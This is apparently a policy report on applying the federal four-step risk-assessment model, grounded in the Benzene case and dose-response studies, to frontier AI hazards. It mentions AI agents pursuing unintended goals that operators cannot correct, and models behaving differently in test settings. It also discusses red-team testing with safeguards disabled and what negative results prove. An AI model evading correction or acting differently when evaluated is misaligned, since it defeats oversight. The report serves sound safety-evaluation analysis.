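# Whether frontier AI hazards fit the federal dose-response model of risk assessment

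## How the Benzene decision and the 1983 report shaped federal risk assessment

US health and safety agencies decide whether to regulate a danger partly by risk assessment, which estimates what harm a substance or activity can do, to whom, and how often. Since the 1980s they have commonly divided risk assessment into four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. Two events gave this model its authority. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal limit on benzene in workplace air, in a case lawyers call Benzene. In 1983 the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book, set out the four steps.

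Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The severe hazards in this report are mainly misuse and loss of control. Someone might use a model to help make or spread a pathogen, or to break into the computer systems that a hospital or power grid depends on. An AI agent might also pursue goals its operators did not intend, in ways they could not correct.

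Frontier AI hazards are not much like benzene. People are not physically exposed to a language model as workers are to a chemical, and a pandemic started with AI help would be a single event rather than a higher rate of disease in a workforce. The question is how far an agency could still carry out each of the four steps for such hazards, and whether it could make a finding of AI risk that a court would uphold.

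A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that is. Risk is the probability of a harm together with its size. Exposure is contact with the hazard, described by who is exposed, to how much, how often and for how long. A sealed drum of benzene is a hazard, but it poses almost no risk until it leaks, because nobody is exposed. Much of the Benzene case was about whether the government had shown a risk or only a hazard.

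### The benzene standard

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates quickly and is used to make motor fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that sets workplace standards, adopted an existing consensus limit of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (10 ppm), averaged over eight hours. As late as 1974, the government's occupational health researchers declined to recommend a lower limit.

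Evidence that benzene causes leukemia was accumulating by then, but nearly all of it came from people who had breathed far more than 10 ppm. One set of studies followed Turkish shoemakers exposed to 150 to 650 ppm. Federal researchers counted seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, compared with an expected 1.4. Their interim report mistakenly put exposures at the plants between zero and 15 ppm, which would have been strong evidence against the existing limit. A 1948 survey of one plant had recorded levels well over 100 ppm, with peaks up to 1,000, and OSHA eventually conceded that it could not tie the deaths to any particular exposure level.

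Only one study suggested that benzene could cause leukemia at exposures below 10 ppm. Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, against 0.2 expected, and the three had apparently been exposed to no more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not call this proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens and no leukemia deaths had been found among workers with much higher benzene exposure.

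In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm anyway, following its standing policy on carcinogens. Once OSHA had established that a substance caused cancer, it assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise. It read the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 as then requiring the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet, which made the size of the risk at 10 ppm irrelevant.

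The 1 ppm figure came from an earlier proceeding on vinyl chloride, where government researchers had picked it because it was about the lowest concentration that simple instruments could detect. It was also above the traces of benzene in ordinary air. The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (1978) instead derives the figure from a customary safety factor of 10 to 100, applied to the lowest level known to do harm. But the Supreme Court plurality later pointed out that OSHA had used that factor only to argue for a limit "substantially less than 10 ppm."

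OSHA also said that it had too little data at low exposures to construct a dose-response curve, a line relating the amount of benzene people breathe to how often they fall ill. An industry witness offered one anyway. According to that curve, the stricter limit would save no more than two lives every six years among about 30,000 workers, one from leukemia and one from some other cancer. OSHA rejected the curve, partly because it distrusted the exposure data behind it and partly because it thought the result was irrelevant, since any increase in cancer risk obliged it to choose the most protective level. It would say only that the benefits of its own rule were "likely to be appreciable." It was far more specific about costs, estimating about $266 million in capital spending and up to $205 million in first-year operating costs to lower the exposure of some 35,000 workers.

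Industry groups sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the limit. The judges accepted that 10 ppm posed some leukemia risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. But they wanted a measurable benefit to weigh against the cost, and the Environmental Law Reporter observed that OSHA had no way of calculating one.

### How the justices divided

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined in full and Justice Powell joined in most parts. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on a different ground, reasoning that Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to choose between lives and costs without saying how. Justice Marshall dissented, joined by Justices Brennan, White and Blackmun.

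The holding rests on the 1970 Act's definition of a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Stevens argued that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, since driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk and few people would call either unsafe. Before OSHA issues any permanent standard, it must therefore find that a significant risk is present and that a change in practices can eliminate or lessen it. OSHA had not made this significant-risk finding. Stevens was also concerned about how much power OSHA would have without this requirement. Government researchers had listed 2,415 potential occupational carcinogens. If proof of hazard alone were enough, OSHA could regulate every proven carcinogen among them to the limit of what industry could bear, however small the risk.

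Stevens gave two examples to illustrate how large a risk must be to count as significant, in a part of the opinion that only Burger and Stewart joined. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapors containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

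The first figure is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from a habit, so they are not really on one scale. Readers often treat them as if they were, with a factor of a million between them, but a probability of harm means little unless the exposure is stated. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks, and if the chances simply add up, one in a billion per drink comes to roughly one in 8,000 over a lifetime.

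The industry's curve implied two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, which is about one in 90,000 per worker per year, or roughly one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. This is a crude calculation and an upper bound, but it falls within a factor of two of the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA could perhaps have adopted the industry's figure and called it significant. Stevens mentioned that OSHA might have meant this, but noted that it had made no express finding. OSHA lost the case more because it had treated the number as irrelevant than because it lacked one.

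Marshall objected that science often cannot measure a risk of this kind, and that the plurality's rule would then leave workers to bear the uncertainty. Stevens, writing for the plurality, denied this, saying that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA need not wait for deaths before acting. Powell went further and thought that if OSHA could support its claim that no known method gave a reasonable estimate, it could find a significant risk on the weight of expert testimony and opinion. Marshall took comfort in this, noting that at least a majority of the justices rejected the view that an agency cannot act when it cannot quantify a risk. His count looks right, since Powell and the four dissenters make five.

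In a passage that Powell did join, however, Stevens suggested that the statute might be unconstitutional unless it required a risk to be "quantified sufficiently" for OSHA to characterize it as significant in an understandable way. Burger quoted those words in his concurrence and added, "Precisely what this means is difficult to say." Still, the decision itself did not require a dose-response curve before OSHA could regulate, whatever proof later courts have demanded.

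### The four steps

Congress asked for the 1983 report when federal decisions on suspected carcinogens such as saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos routinely ended in public fights. It wanted the science behind these decisions to be more reliable and objective. It asked the committee to consider whether to separate the people who assess risks from the people who write rules, whether one organization should assess risks for every agency, and whether all agencies should follow uniform guidelines.

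Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, traces the request for the 1983 report to lobbying by the American Industrial Health Council, a trade group that had fought OSHA's cancer policy and hoped to extend the victory in Benzene. Its staff drafted the appropriations language that funded the study. The group wanted an independent science panel to take over cancer assessments from the agencies, but it did not get one. The National Research Council committee concluded that the basic problem was sparse and uncertain data, which no reorganization would fix, and advised against moving risk assessment out of the agencies. It asked the agencies instead to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and managing it.

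The committee described assessment as characterizing the harm that may follow from exposure to a hazard, and management as choosing among possible regulatory responses in light of the assessment, politics, cost and engineering. It accepted that assessment mixes science with policy, because assessors must make choices where data run out, such as whether to count benign tumors as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. A standing choice of this kind is called a default assumption. The committee asked agencies to make these choices openly and not to let a chemical's economic importance influence them.

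The significant-risk finding involves both assessment and management. Estimating the size of the risk is part of assessment, but whether a risk of that size is acceptable is a value judgment, which the committee placed under management. Stevens had said much the same in a footnote, writing that OSHA must support its finding on the level of risk with evidence but will decide whether that level is significant largely on policy grounds.

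*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' report, gives the full definitions of the four steps. In them, "agent" means whatever causes the harm, usually a chemical, not an AI agent. The last column below compares OSHA's 1978 benzene rule with these definitions, which did not yet exist when OSHA wrote the rule.

| Step | What the assessor works out | Where OSHA stood on benzene in 1978 |
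|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Whether exposure to an agent can increase the incidence of a health condition | Complete: benzene causes leukemia |
| Dose-response assessment | How the incidence of the effect varies with the dose people receive | Declined: OSHA said the data would not support a curve |
| Exposure assessment | How intense, frequent and long human exposures are, or might be for a new chemical | Partial: OSHA estimated 629,000 exposed workers in the industries covered, but the breakdown by industry adds up to only about 347,000 |
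| Risk characterization | The incidence to expect under those exposures, with the uncertainties | A phrase: benefits "likely to be appreciable" |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the framework almost immediately under its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, and by the end of the 1980s quantitative risk assessment underlay many of its programs. Boyd criticizes this change, arguing that the demand for numbers has mainly restrained regulators by drawing them into endless disputes over models. His best example is EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin, which had run for more than thirty years and produced estimates differing by three orders of magnitude. This is strong evidence about EPA's practice but weaker evidence against the 1983 definitions, which require much less than that practice came to involve.

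Summaries of the 1983 report tend to state its position more strictly than the report did. EPA's web page *The NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm*, as of January 2021, describes the four steps as "integral to any risk assessment," but the committee wrote that risk assessments contain "some or all" of them. The committee also included qualitative expressions of risk in its definition, reasoning that quantitative estimates are not always feasible and that agencies may avoid them for policy reasons.

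The committee allowed an assessment to end after the first step. According to the National Academies chapter, this can happen when the assessor finds no adverse effect, or when an agency chooses to regulate without further analysis because of its policy or statute. The standard example of such a statute is the Delaney clause, a provision of federal food law that bans additives that cause cancer. Under a law like that, the assessor may only need to confirm that the hazard exists.

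The committee's subject was also fairly narrow. It was mainly concerned with cancer from chemicals, and it looked chiefly at EPA, OSHA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It thought only that its conclusions "may be applicable" to other federal programs to reduce health risks. Its definitions closely fit this focus on chemicals, since they are based on doses, exposed populations and incidence, which is the rate at which many similar cases occur. They do not provide for a person who sets out to cause the harm, or for a catastrophe that has never happened. Applying them to frontier AI extends them well past anything the committee examined.

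### A finding and a procedure

Benzene, which interprets one statute, requires OSHA to make a finding when it issues a permanent standard, but largely leaves the method of reaching that finding to the agency. The 1983 report supplied a common procedure for organizing whatever evidence an agency has, and it has no legal force of its own. The Court did not order agencies to follow the report's four steps, as people often assume, because the report did not yet exist.

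An agency can therefore satisfy the committee's definitions and still fail the plurality's test. OSHA in substance stopped its benzene assessment at hazard identification and went straight to regulation. The committee's definitions allow that, but the plurality's reading of the 1970 Act did not, because OSHA had shown that benzene causes leukemia without finding that the risk at 10 ppm was significant. The reverse may also be possible. At least on Powell's view, an agency with no usable dose-response curve might still make the finding from expert judgment if it could defend its claim that no better method was available. The lack of a curve for frontier AI would therefore not settle the legal question, and an agency would first have to look at what its own statute requires it to find.

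## How benzene exposure was turned into an estimate of deaths

The Supreme Court's decision meant OSHA had to estimate how many workers benzene would kill at 10 ppm, and how many of those deaths a 1 ppm limit would prevent. The agency had an estimate by 1987, based partly on a new study of the Ohio workers. Their leukemia deaths had been hard to interpret in the 1970s because nobody knew how much benzene they had breathed.

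### Reconstructing the exposures

The Ohio plants made a thin rubber film. Workers dissolved natural rubber in benzene, spread the solution on a conveyor and let the benzene evaporate. *NIOSH Testimony on Benzene and Leukemia* (Millar, 1985), submitted to OSHA, included a draft of the new study by Robert Rinsky and six colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency.

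Rinsky's team built a table with a row for each type of job and a column for each year, and tried to put an average benzene concentration in every cell. They used inspectors' air measurements where these existed. They filled the other cells by interpolating between earlier and later readings, or by carrying the nearest reading forward or back. Few readings survived from one of the two locations, so they used figures from the other, which ran nearly the same process. They left the final decisions on how to fill these gaps to a statistics intern who did not know which workers had fallen ill.

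They then went through each man's job history and added up his daily exposures. The total is in ppm-years, where one ppm-year is a year of work in air averaging 1 ppm. Ten years at 4 ppm and 40 years at 1 ppm both come to 40 ppm-years.

The team admitted that air surveys had probably missed spills and breakdowns, and that the table ignored benzene absorbed through the skin. They thought their figures were more likely too high than too low, because inspectors had usually sought out trouble spots. If so, the deaths came from less benzene than the study assumes, and each ppm is more dangerous than it implies. But the 1948 survey that found levels well over 100 ppm at one plant suggests the figures were too low, and other researchers later proposed their own estimates. *Benzene Exposure and Hematopoietic Mortality* (Rinsky, Hornung and colleagues, 2002) reports that leukemia deaths rose significantly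 with exposure under each set of estimates. The link between benzene and leukemia is therefore secure, but how steeply the risk rises with exposure is less certain.

The team compared the workers' leukemia deaths through 1981 with the number expected if the workers had died of leukemia at the national rates for white men of the same ages. The result is a standardized mortality ratio, in which 100 means as many deaths as expected and 200 means twice as many. Rinsky and colleagues published the final figures, for 1,165 men, in *Benzene and leukemia* (1987).

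| Cumulative exposure (ppm-years) | Equivalent average over 40 years | Leukemia deaths in the 1985 draft: observed (expected) | Ratio in the draft | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Under 1 ppm | 2 (1.89) | 105 | 109 |
| 40 to 199 | 1 to 5 ppm | 2 (0.63) | 314 | 322 |
| 200 to 399 | 5 to 10 ppm | 3 (0.17) | 1,757 | 1,186 |
| 400 or more | 10 ppm or more | 2 (0.04) | 4,535 | 6,637 |

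The ratios rise steeply, but they are based on only nine deaths. Between the draft and the published paper, the ratio in the top band rose by almost half and the ratio in the band below it fell by a third. Moving a single death across the 400 ppm-year line would have about that effect, and the 2002 follow-up does list two deaths in the lower of those bands and three in the higher. The upward trend was more stable than the individual ratios. The ratios still rose from each band to the next whether the team halved or doubled the width of the bands.

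The team also fitted a curve by comparing each man who had died of leukemia with ten men of similar age who were still alive. In the draft, 40 years of exposure to 10 ppm of benzene multiplied the odds of dying of leukemia by 221, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9,897. By 1996, six more of the exposed white men had died of leukemia, and a curve of the same form fitted to the longer record implies a multiplier of about 8. The overall ratio also fell, from 337 to 256. Rinsky and colleagues took this as a sign that the excess risk fades after exposure stops.

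### From cumulative exposure to deaths

A regulator cannot estimate deaths from a mortality ratio without also knowing how common leukemia is without benzene, because doubling a very small risk still leaves a small one. The 2002 follow-up has enough information for an example. In its preferred model, which is linear, each ppm-year of benzene exposure raises a worker's risk of dying of leukemia by 2.33% of the normal risk.

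1. A worker who spends 45 years at 1 ppm accumulates 45 ppm-years.
2. The relative risk is 1 + (0.0233 × 45), or about 2.05, so the worker's risk has roughly doubled.
3. At national death rates, leukemia would account for 5.9 of the 663 deaths expected among the white men in the study, or about 9 in every 1,000.
4. The excess is 9 × 1.05, or a little over 9 deaths per 1,000 workers.

The third step is a shortcut, because a proper calculation would follow the workers year by year and allow for those who die of something else first. Still, the result is close to OSHA's. Mirer (2016), in *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, reports that the agency's 1987 analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the old limit of 10 ppm would mean about 100 deaths per 1,000. OSHA still cited its benzene estimate when it set a new limit for a form of chromium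 that causes lung cancer, noting that the 10 to 45 deaths per 1,000 workers it expected to remain overlapped its estimate for the current benzene limit (OSHA, 2006).

OSHA treats a career-long risk of 1 in 1,000 as clearly significant, a benchmark it takes from Justice Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA estimated that the risk at 1 ppm was ten times that benchmark. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) still set the limit at 1 ppm, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm. Mirer explains that feasibility determined how low the limit could go. OSHA told reporters for the Center for Public Integrity's *Methodology of Unequal Risk investigation* that it had never issued a standard strict enough to bring the estimated risk below 1 in 1,000.

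These figures all describe someone who spends an entire career working in air at exactly the legal limit. To estimate deaths in a real population, an assessor also needs to know how many people are exposed at each concentration. In *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine tried to estimate how many deaths resulted from leaving the limit at 10 ppm between 1978 and 1987. They started with 238,000 exposed workers in seven occupational groups. About 9,600 of them breathed between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 breathed more than 10, so the stricter limit of 1 ppm would have changed conditions for about one worker in 24.

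They estimated the risk from dose-response data in three studies, which gave between 44 and 152 excess leukemia deaths, evidently per 1,000 workers, from 45 years at 10 ppm. They assumed that lower or shorter exposures would cause proportionately fewer deaths. If the 9,600 workers breathed an average of 4 ppm more than the stricter limit would have allowed, for all nine years, each would have had 36 extra ppm-years of exposure. That is 8% of the 450 ppm-years (45 years at 10 ppm) used for the published risk. Their excess risk would therefore be 8% of 44 to 152 deaths per 1,000, which is about 3.5 to 12 per 1,000, or 34 to 117 deaths among all 9,600.

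The Mount Sinai researchers estimated 30 to 490 deaths. The highest death count is about sixteen times the lowest, but the highest of their three risk figures is only about three and a half times the lowest. The rest of the spread presumably comes from uncertainty about how much benzene people were breathing. The researchers concluded that courts should accept strong evidence of harm even when it is incomplete. Their estimate supports that conclusion only to the extent that one accepts that risk is proportional to exposure, because most of the people it covers breathed far less benzene than the workers whose deaths established the curve.

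### Extrapolating to low doses

The lowest exposure band of the Ohio study, which corresponds to the 1 ppm limit, had two leukemia deaths, against an expected 1.9. The confidence interval ran from 12 to 382 percent of the expected number. Taken alone, those deaths are compatible with no effect and with nearly four times the normal risk. The estimate for 1 ppm therefore depends on a curve supported mostly by data from much heavier exposures, and on how the assessor extends that curve to lower exposures.

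If the curve is linear, a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the excess risk, all the way down to zero. If it is sublinear, the risk falls faster than the dose, so a tenth of the dose might carry a thirtieth of the risk. If there is a threshold, there is no excess risk below it. A supralinear curve leaves more risk at low doses than a straight line would.

Rinsky and colleagues fitted three curves to the 2002 data and found that all three fit very well. The table below shows what their published equations imply for 45 years of exposure, using the same rough figure for normal leukemia deaths as before.

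| Average exposure | Linear curve | Exponential curve (sublinear) | Power curve (supralinear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ppm | 93 excess deaths per 1,000 | 83 | 66 |
| 1 ppm | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.1 ppm | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6 |

At 10 ppm, the choice of curve hardly matters. At 1 ppm, the highest estimate is about eleven times the lowest, but all three exceed OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000, so an agency would not have to choose among them to defend a finding of significant risk. At 0.1 ppm, the limit NIOSH recommends, the straight line gives a risk almost exactly at the benchmark, while one of the other curves gives a risk well above it and the other a risk well below it.

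OSHA had the same problem with beryllium, a metal that causes lung cancer. In its rule lowering the limit from 2 to 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter, OSHA (2017) relied on a study of 5,436 men that produced six estimates by fitting three types of curve, each with and without certain workers. The estimates ran from 33 to 170 excess deaths per 1,000 at the old limit, a fivefold range, and from 2.7 to 30 at the new one, an elevenfold range. OSHA called its lung cancer figures less certain than its figures for beryllium's other lung disease, because it had extrapolated the cancer figures from much higher exposures. It did not need to choose among the six estimates, though, because even the lowest was above 1 in 1,000.

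Benzene and beryllium are unusually favorable cases because assessors have data on human deaths for both. For most chemicals, they have data only from rats or mice. In the standard design that the National Academies chapter describes, one group of animals gets the highest dose it can tolerate, a second gets half that, and a third gets none. This design is good for finding out whether a chemical causes cancer but poor for drawing a dose-response curve, because it supplies only one or two points, at doses far above any that people encounter. Assessors must also convert animal doses to human ones, and the choice of conversion method can change the result by a factor of up to 35. Animals also don't always get the same disease as people. Mirer notes that a 1986 federal study of benzene found several kinds of tumor in rats and mice but no leukemia.

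More animals would not solve the problem. The largest experiment as of 1983 used 24,000 animals and aimed only to find the dose that raises tumor rates by one percentage point, while agencies often worry about smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Another National Academy of Sciences committee used three models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen found in some foods, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold difference between the lowest and highest.

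Biology can rule out some curves. The 1983 committee thought most specialists would dismiss a supralinear curve because it is hard to imagine a mechanism for one. It considered a threshold plausible but impossible to confirm. The 24,000-animal experiment at first seemed to show a threshold for bladder tumors, but analysts replotted the data on a finer scale and found that tumors increased with dose even at the lowest doses. People also differ in susceptibility, so even if every individual has a threshold, there may be no dose that is safe for everyone.

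### Default assumptions and the people who set them

The data often cannot determine the shape of the curve, so agencies rely on a default assumption. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gives EPA's cancer guidelines as an example. They directed assessors to extend the curve to low doses using a procedure that in practice yields a straight line near zero, unless there was adequate evidence for something else, such as a threshold. This puts the burden of persuasion on anyone who wants to depart from the line.

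For most toxic effects other than cancer, toxicologists long assumed that a low enough dose was harmless. In the early 1950s two Food and Drug Administration scientists, O. G. Fitzhugh and A. Lehman, proposed finding the highest dose that had no observed effect on animals and dividing it by 100. They allowed a factor of ten for people being more sensitive than animals, and another ten for some people being more sensitive than others. They promised "reasonable certainty of no harm" but did not estimate a probability. Scientists treated carcinogens differently because they suspected, largely from research on radiation, that even one molecule might slightly raise the risk of cancer.

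The choice is partly policy because the two mistakes hurt different people. If an agency wrongly assumes a straight line, companies spend money removing harmless traces, and if it wrongly assumes a threshold, some people get cancer from the exposure and nobody can tell which ones. Toxicology can help estimate how likely each mistake is, but it cannot determine which is worse. The 1983 committee warned that an assessor who chooses case by case can favor strict assumptions for chemicals the agency wants to regulate and lenient ones for the rest. With a standing default, assessors have less room to do this, and others are more likely to notice if they do.

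Since 2025 the leaders of the federal government have been changing some of these defaults. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes two cases. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that any dose of radiation adds a proportional risk of cancer. US radiation protection has relied on this model since the 1950s, and the commission rejected petitions to abandon it as recently as 2021. According to the order, the model and the related practice of keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results." The order gave the commission eighteen months to adopt fixed limits instead. It was one of four orders meant to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

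A government can legitimately decide that a default is too cautious, since a default is partly a policy choice. But the order presents its decision as a correction of the science, when it looks more like a choice to accept a different balance of mistakes. The petitioners whom the commission turned down in 2021 had argued that low doses of radiation are harmless or even beneficial, a scientific claim that evidence could support. According to the essay, the order cites no evidence for that claim and responds to no new findings about radiation and cancer.

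The other case is EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which for nearly forty years has produced the agency's main assessments of how dangerous individual chemicals are. EPA's deputy administrator has told staff in a memo to stop using IRIS and leave such assessments to the agency's policy offices. A proposed rule would also change the methods used to regulate chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, including asbestos and formaldehyde. Chris Frey, who ran EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that decisions would now "dictate the science."

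The memo moves the choice of assumptions to policy offices without specifying which ones they should use. It does not plainly contradict the 1983 report, since those offices could still keep assessment and management conceptually distinct. But the people in those offices have the strongest reasons to want a particular answer, and without a central program it will be harder to tell whether they have applied the same assumptions to every chemical.

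### Conditions for an informative curve

Despite these disputes, OSHA could see from the benzene curve that the risk at the old limit was far above any plausible benchmark, and could make a usable estimate of what a lower limit would achieve. Five features of the case made this possible. They are an inference from the benzene work, and the 1983 committee did not list them as requirements, but a dose-response curve for any hazard is harder to interpret the fewer of them are present.

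1. The agent is stable and identifiable. Benzene in 1987 was the same molecule as benzene in 1940, so deaths from the old plants were evidence about new ones. Chemicals meet this condition less well when people encounter them in mixtures. Smoking and asbestos together cause far more cancer than data on each alone would predict, and the Ohio workers had probably spent time in other parts of the factories, around other materials.

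2. One scale captures the dose. Ppm-years worked well for benzene, and when Rinsky's team tested length of employment and average intensity as alternatives, cumulative exposure predicted leukemia best. But the scale treats a short, heavy exposure as equal to a long, light one, and it leaves out contact with the skin. Beryllium shows how messy this can get. At an Alabama machining plant, workers whose most exposed job fell in the top quarter had less beryllium disease than those in the quarter below. OSHA noted that such patterns may arise because healthier workers stay in the dirtier jobs, or because someone has misjudged the exposures.

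3. The harm happens often enough to count. Nine leukemia deaths were sufficient because fewer than three were expected. They were barely sufficient, as the confidence interval reaching 9,897 makes clear, and nobody has directly counted a cancer risk of one in a million for any chemical.

4. Each person's risk is roughly independent of everyone else's. One worker's leukemia does not give leukemia to the next. Multiplying individual risk by the number of workers gives the right average even without independence, but independence makes the actual toll likely to fall near that average. It also lets researchers treat nine deaths as nine separate pieces of evidence. A burst tank that poisons a whole shift at once breaks this condition, and a curve based on ordinary working days says little about it.

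5. The agent does not react to being tested or controlled. Benzene evaporates at the same rate whether or not an inspector is sampling the air, and when a factory seals one leak the vapor does not look for another way out. The people around a chemical are less passive. Inspectors sample where they expect trouble, which skews the record, and companies sometimes hide what they know. DuPont's toxicologists had evidence by about 1961 that low doses of the compounds now called forever chemicals enlarged the livers of rats, and the company suppressed it.

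## Identifying hazards through capability tests and incidents

OSHA finished hazard identification for benzene when it established that benzene causes leukemia. For frontier AI, the equivalent step is to establish whether a model, or an agent built on one, can cause a severe harm or help someone else cause it. The answer depends on capability, meaning what the system can do when someone directs it, for both misuse and loss of control. Loss of control also depends on conduct, meaning what the system does when nobody has asked for the harm.

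The 1983 committee accepted four kinds of evidence that a chemical is a hazard, and the National Academies chapter explains how much weight each deserves. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Evidence about a chemical | Weight the 1983 committee gave it | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology: disease among exposed people | Most convincing, but hard to accumulate | Records of incidents |
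| Animal tests | Most commonly available, and generally reliable | Demanding evaluations of agents in simulated settings |
| Short-term laboratory tests, such as whether the chemical causes mutations | Supporting evidence, rarely if ever enough alone | Benchmarks |
| Structural similarity to known carcinogens | Useful for choosing what to test | Training-compute thresholds |

### Screening by compute and benchmarks

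Chemists sometimes suspect a new compound because its structure resembles that of a known carcinogen. Experiments supported such comparisons for only a few classes of chemicals, so the committee recommended using the comparisons mainly to decide what to investigate. Governments have used training compute, the number of calculations that go into building a model, in much the same way. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations need extra oversight.

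The main advantage of a compute threshold is that an agency can apply it before there is a model to test. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that large training runs need large data centers, so the companies that supply computing power may notice a new model even if its developer reports nothing.

But compute is a much cruder guide than molecular structure. It is closer to a chemical's weight, because it measures the size of the training run and not what the model can do afterwards. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and they can add abilities after training. What an agent can do also depends on how much computing power it uses while it works. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that raising the cap on this power changed both the capability it measured and how fast the frontier appeared to move.

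Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or short tasks that testers can run and score quickly. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, tests knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says in its guide *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that companies use benchmarks to compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, they may not need to test it further.

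A positive mutation test has a biological link to cancer, because most chemical carcinogens also cause mutations. The link between a benchmark and a real attack is weaker. A model may answer questions about viruses correctly and still give little help with laboratory work. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, adds that knowledge scores overstate risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. That objection matters less for identifying a hazard, because a model that refuses still has the ability. Still, a high score deserves about as much weight as the committee gave a positive mutation test. It justifies a better test but rarely settles whether the model is hazardous.

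### How evaluators test a model

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. In demanding evaluations, specialists first work out how an attack might unfold and which steps most would-be attackers fail to complete. Testers then build tasks around those steps, give the model tools and a computing budget, run it several times, and compare the results with a baseline such as human experts' performance.

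The Frontier Model Forum describes two main designs for capability tests. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help attackers past one obstacle that specialists think holds them back, for example by guiding a novice through laboratory work. If it can't, the developer can conclude that the obstacle remains, provided the specialists identified it correctly. A threat simulation avoids that assumption by running a long stretch of the scenario from start to finish. In biology this may mean comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't, and such a trial is also relevant to dose and response.

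Testers often switch off the safeguards that would block dangerous requests in the released product. Toxicologists give laboratory animals the highest tolerable dose for a similar reason, since a small group may not show the weaker effect of a lower dose. Some scientists object that high doses overwhelm the body's normal defenses and cause harm that ordinary exposure would not. A developer could likewise object that the released product would have refused the request. Both objections are fair, but the developer's bears more on how often the harm will happen than on whether the system can cause it.

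AI evaluators have one advantage over toxicologists, who use rats as stand-ins for people. An agent evaluation can test the actual system that people are worried about. But the setting is artificial, and a model may behave differently in a simulated company network than in a real one.

### What positive and negative results establish

A reproducible positive result shows that the system has the tested ability under the conditions of the test, but not how often anyone will use that ability or whether the released product would allow it. A negative result is harder to interpret because a capable model might not have produced the dangerous output during the test.

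Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a negative result provides. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200. The tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, and sees no harmful output. The chance of that is 0.99^520 at the higher rate and 0.995^520 at the lower one. The clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is fairly strong evidence for that rate over the higher one.

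The same clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. It favors a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. It barely distinguishes 1 in 200,000 from 1 in 100,000, and by Kaur's formula the tester would need about 460,000 clean prompts to favor the lower of those rates by a factor of 10. Kaur compares eight sets of tests with this standard and concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

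Like more prompts, a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can make a negative result more informative. Suppose a skilled team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail on an acceptable model as on a dangerous one. If it would break 85% of acceptable models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real team. Before relying on a negative result, an agency would have to measure how often the testers' method detects an ability known to be present.

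### Test results in cyber, autonomy and biology

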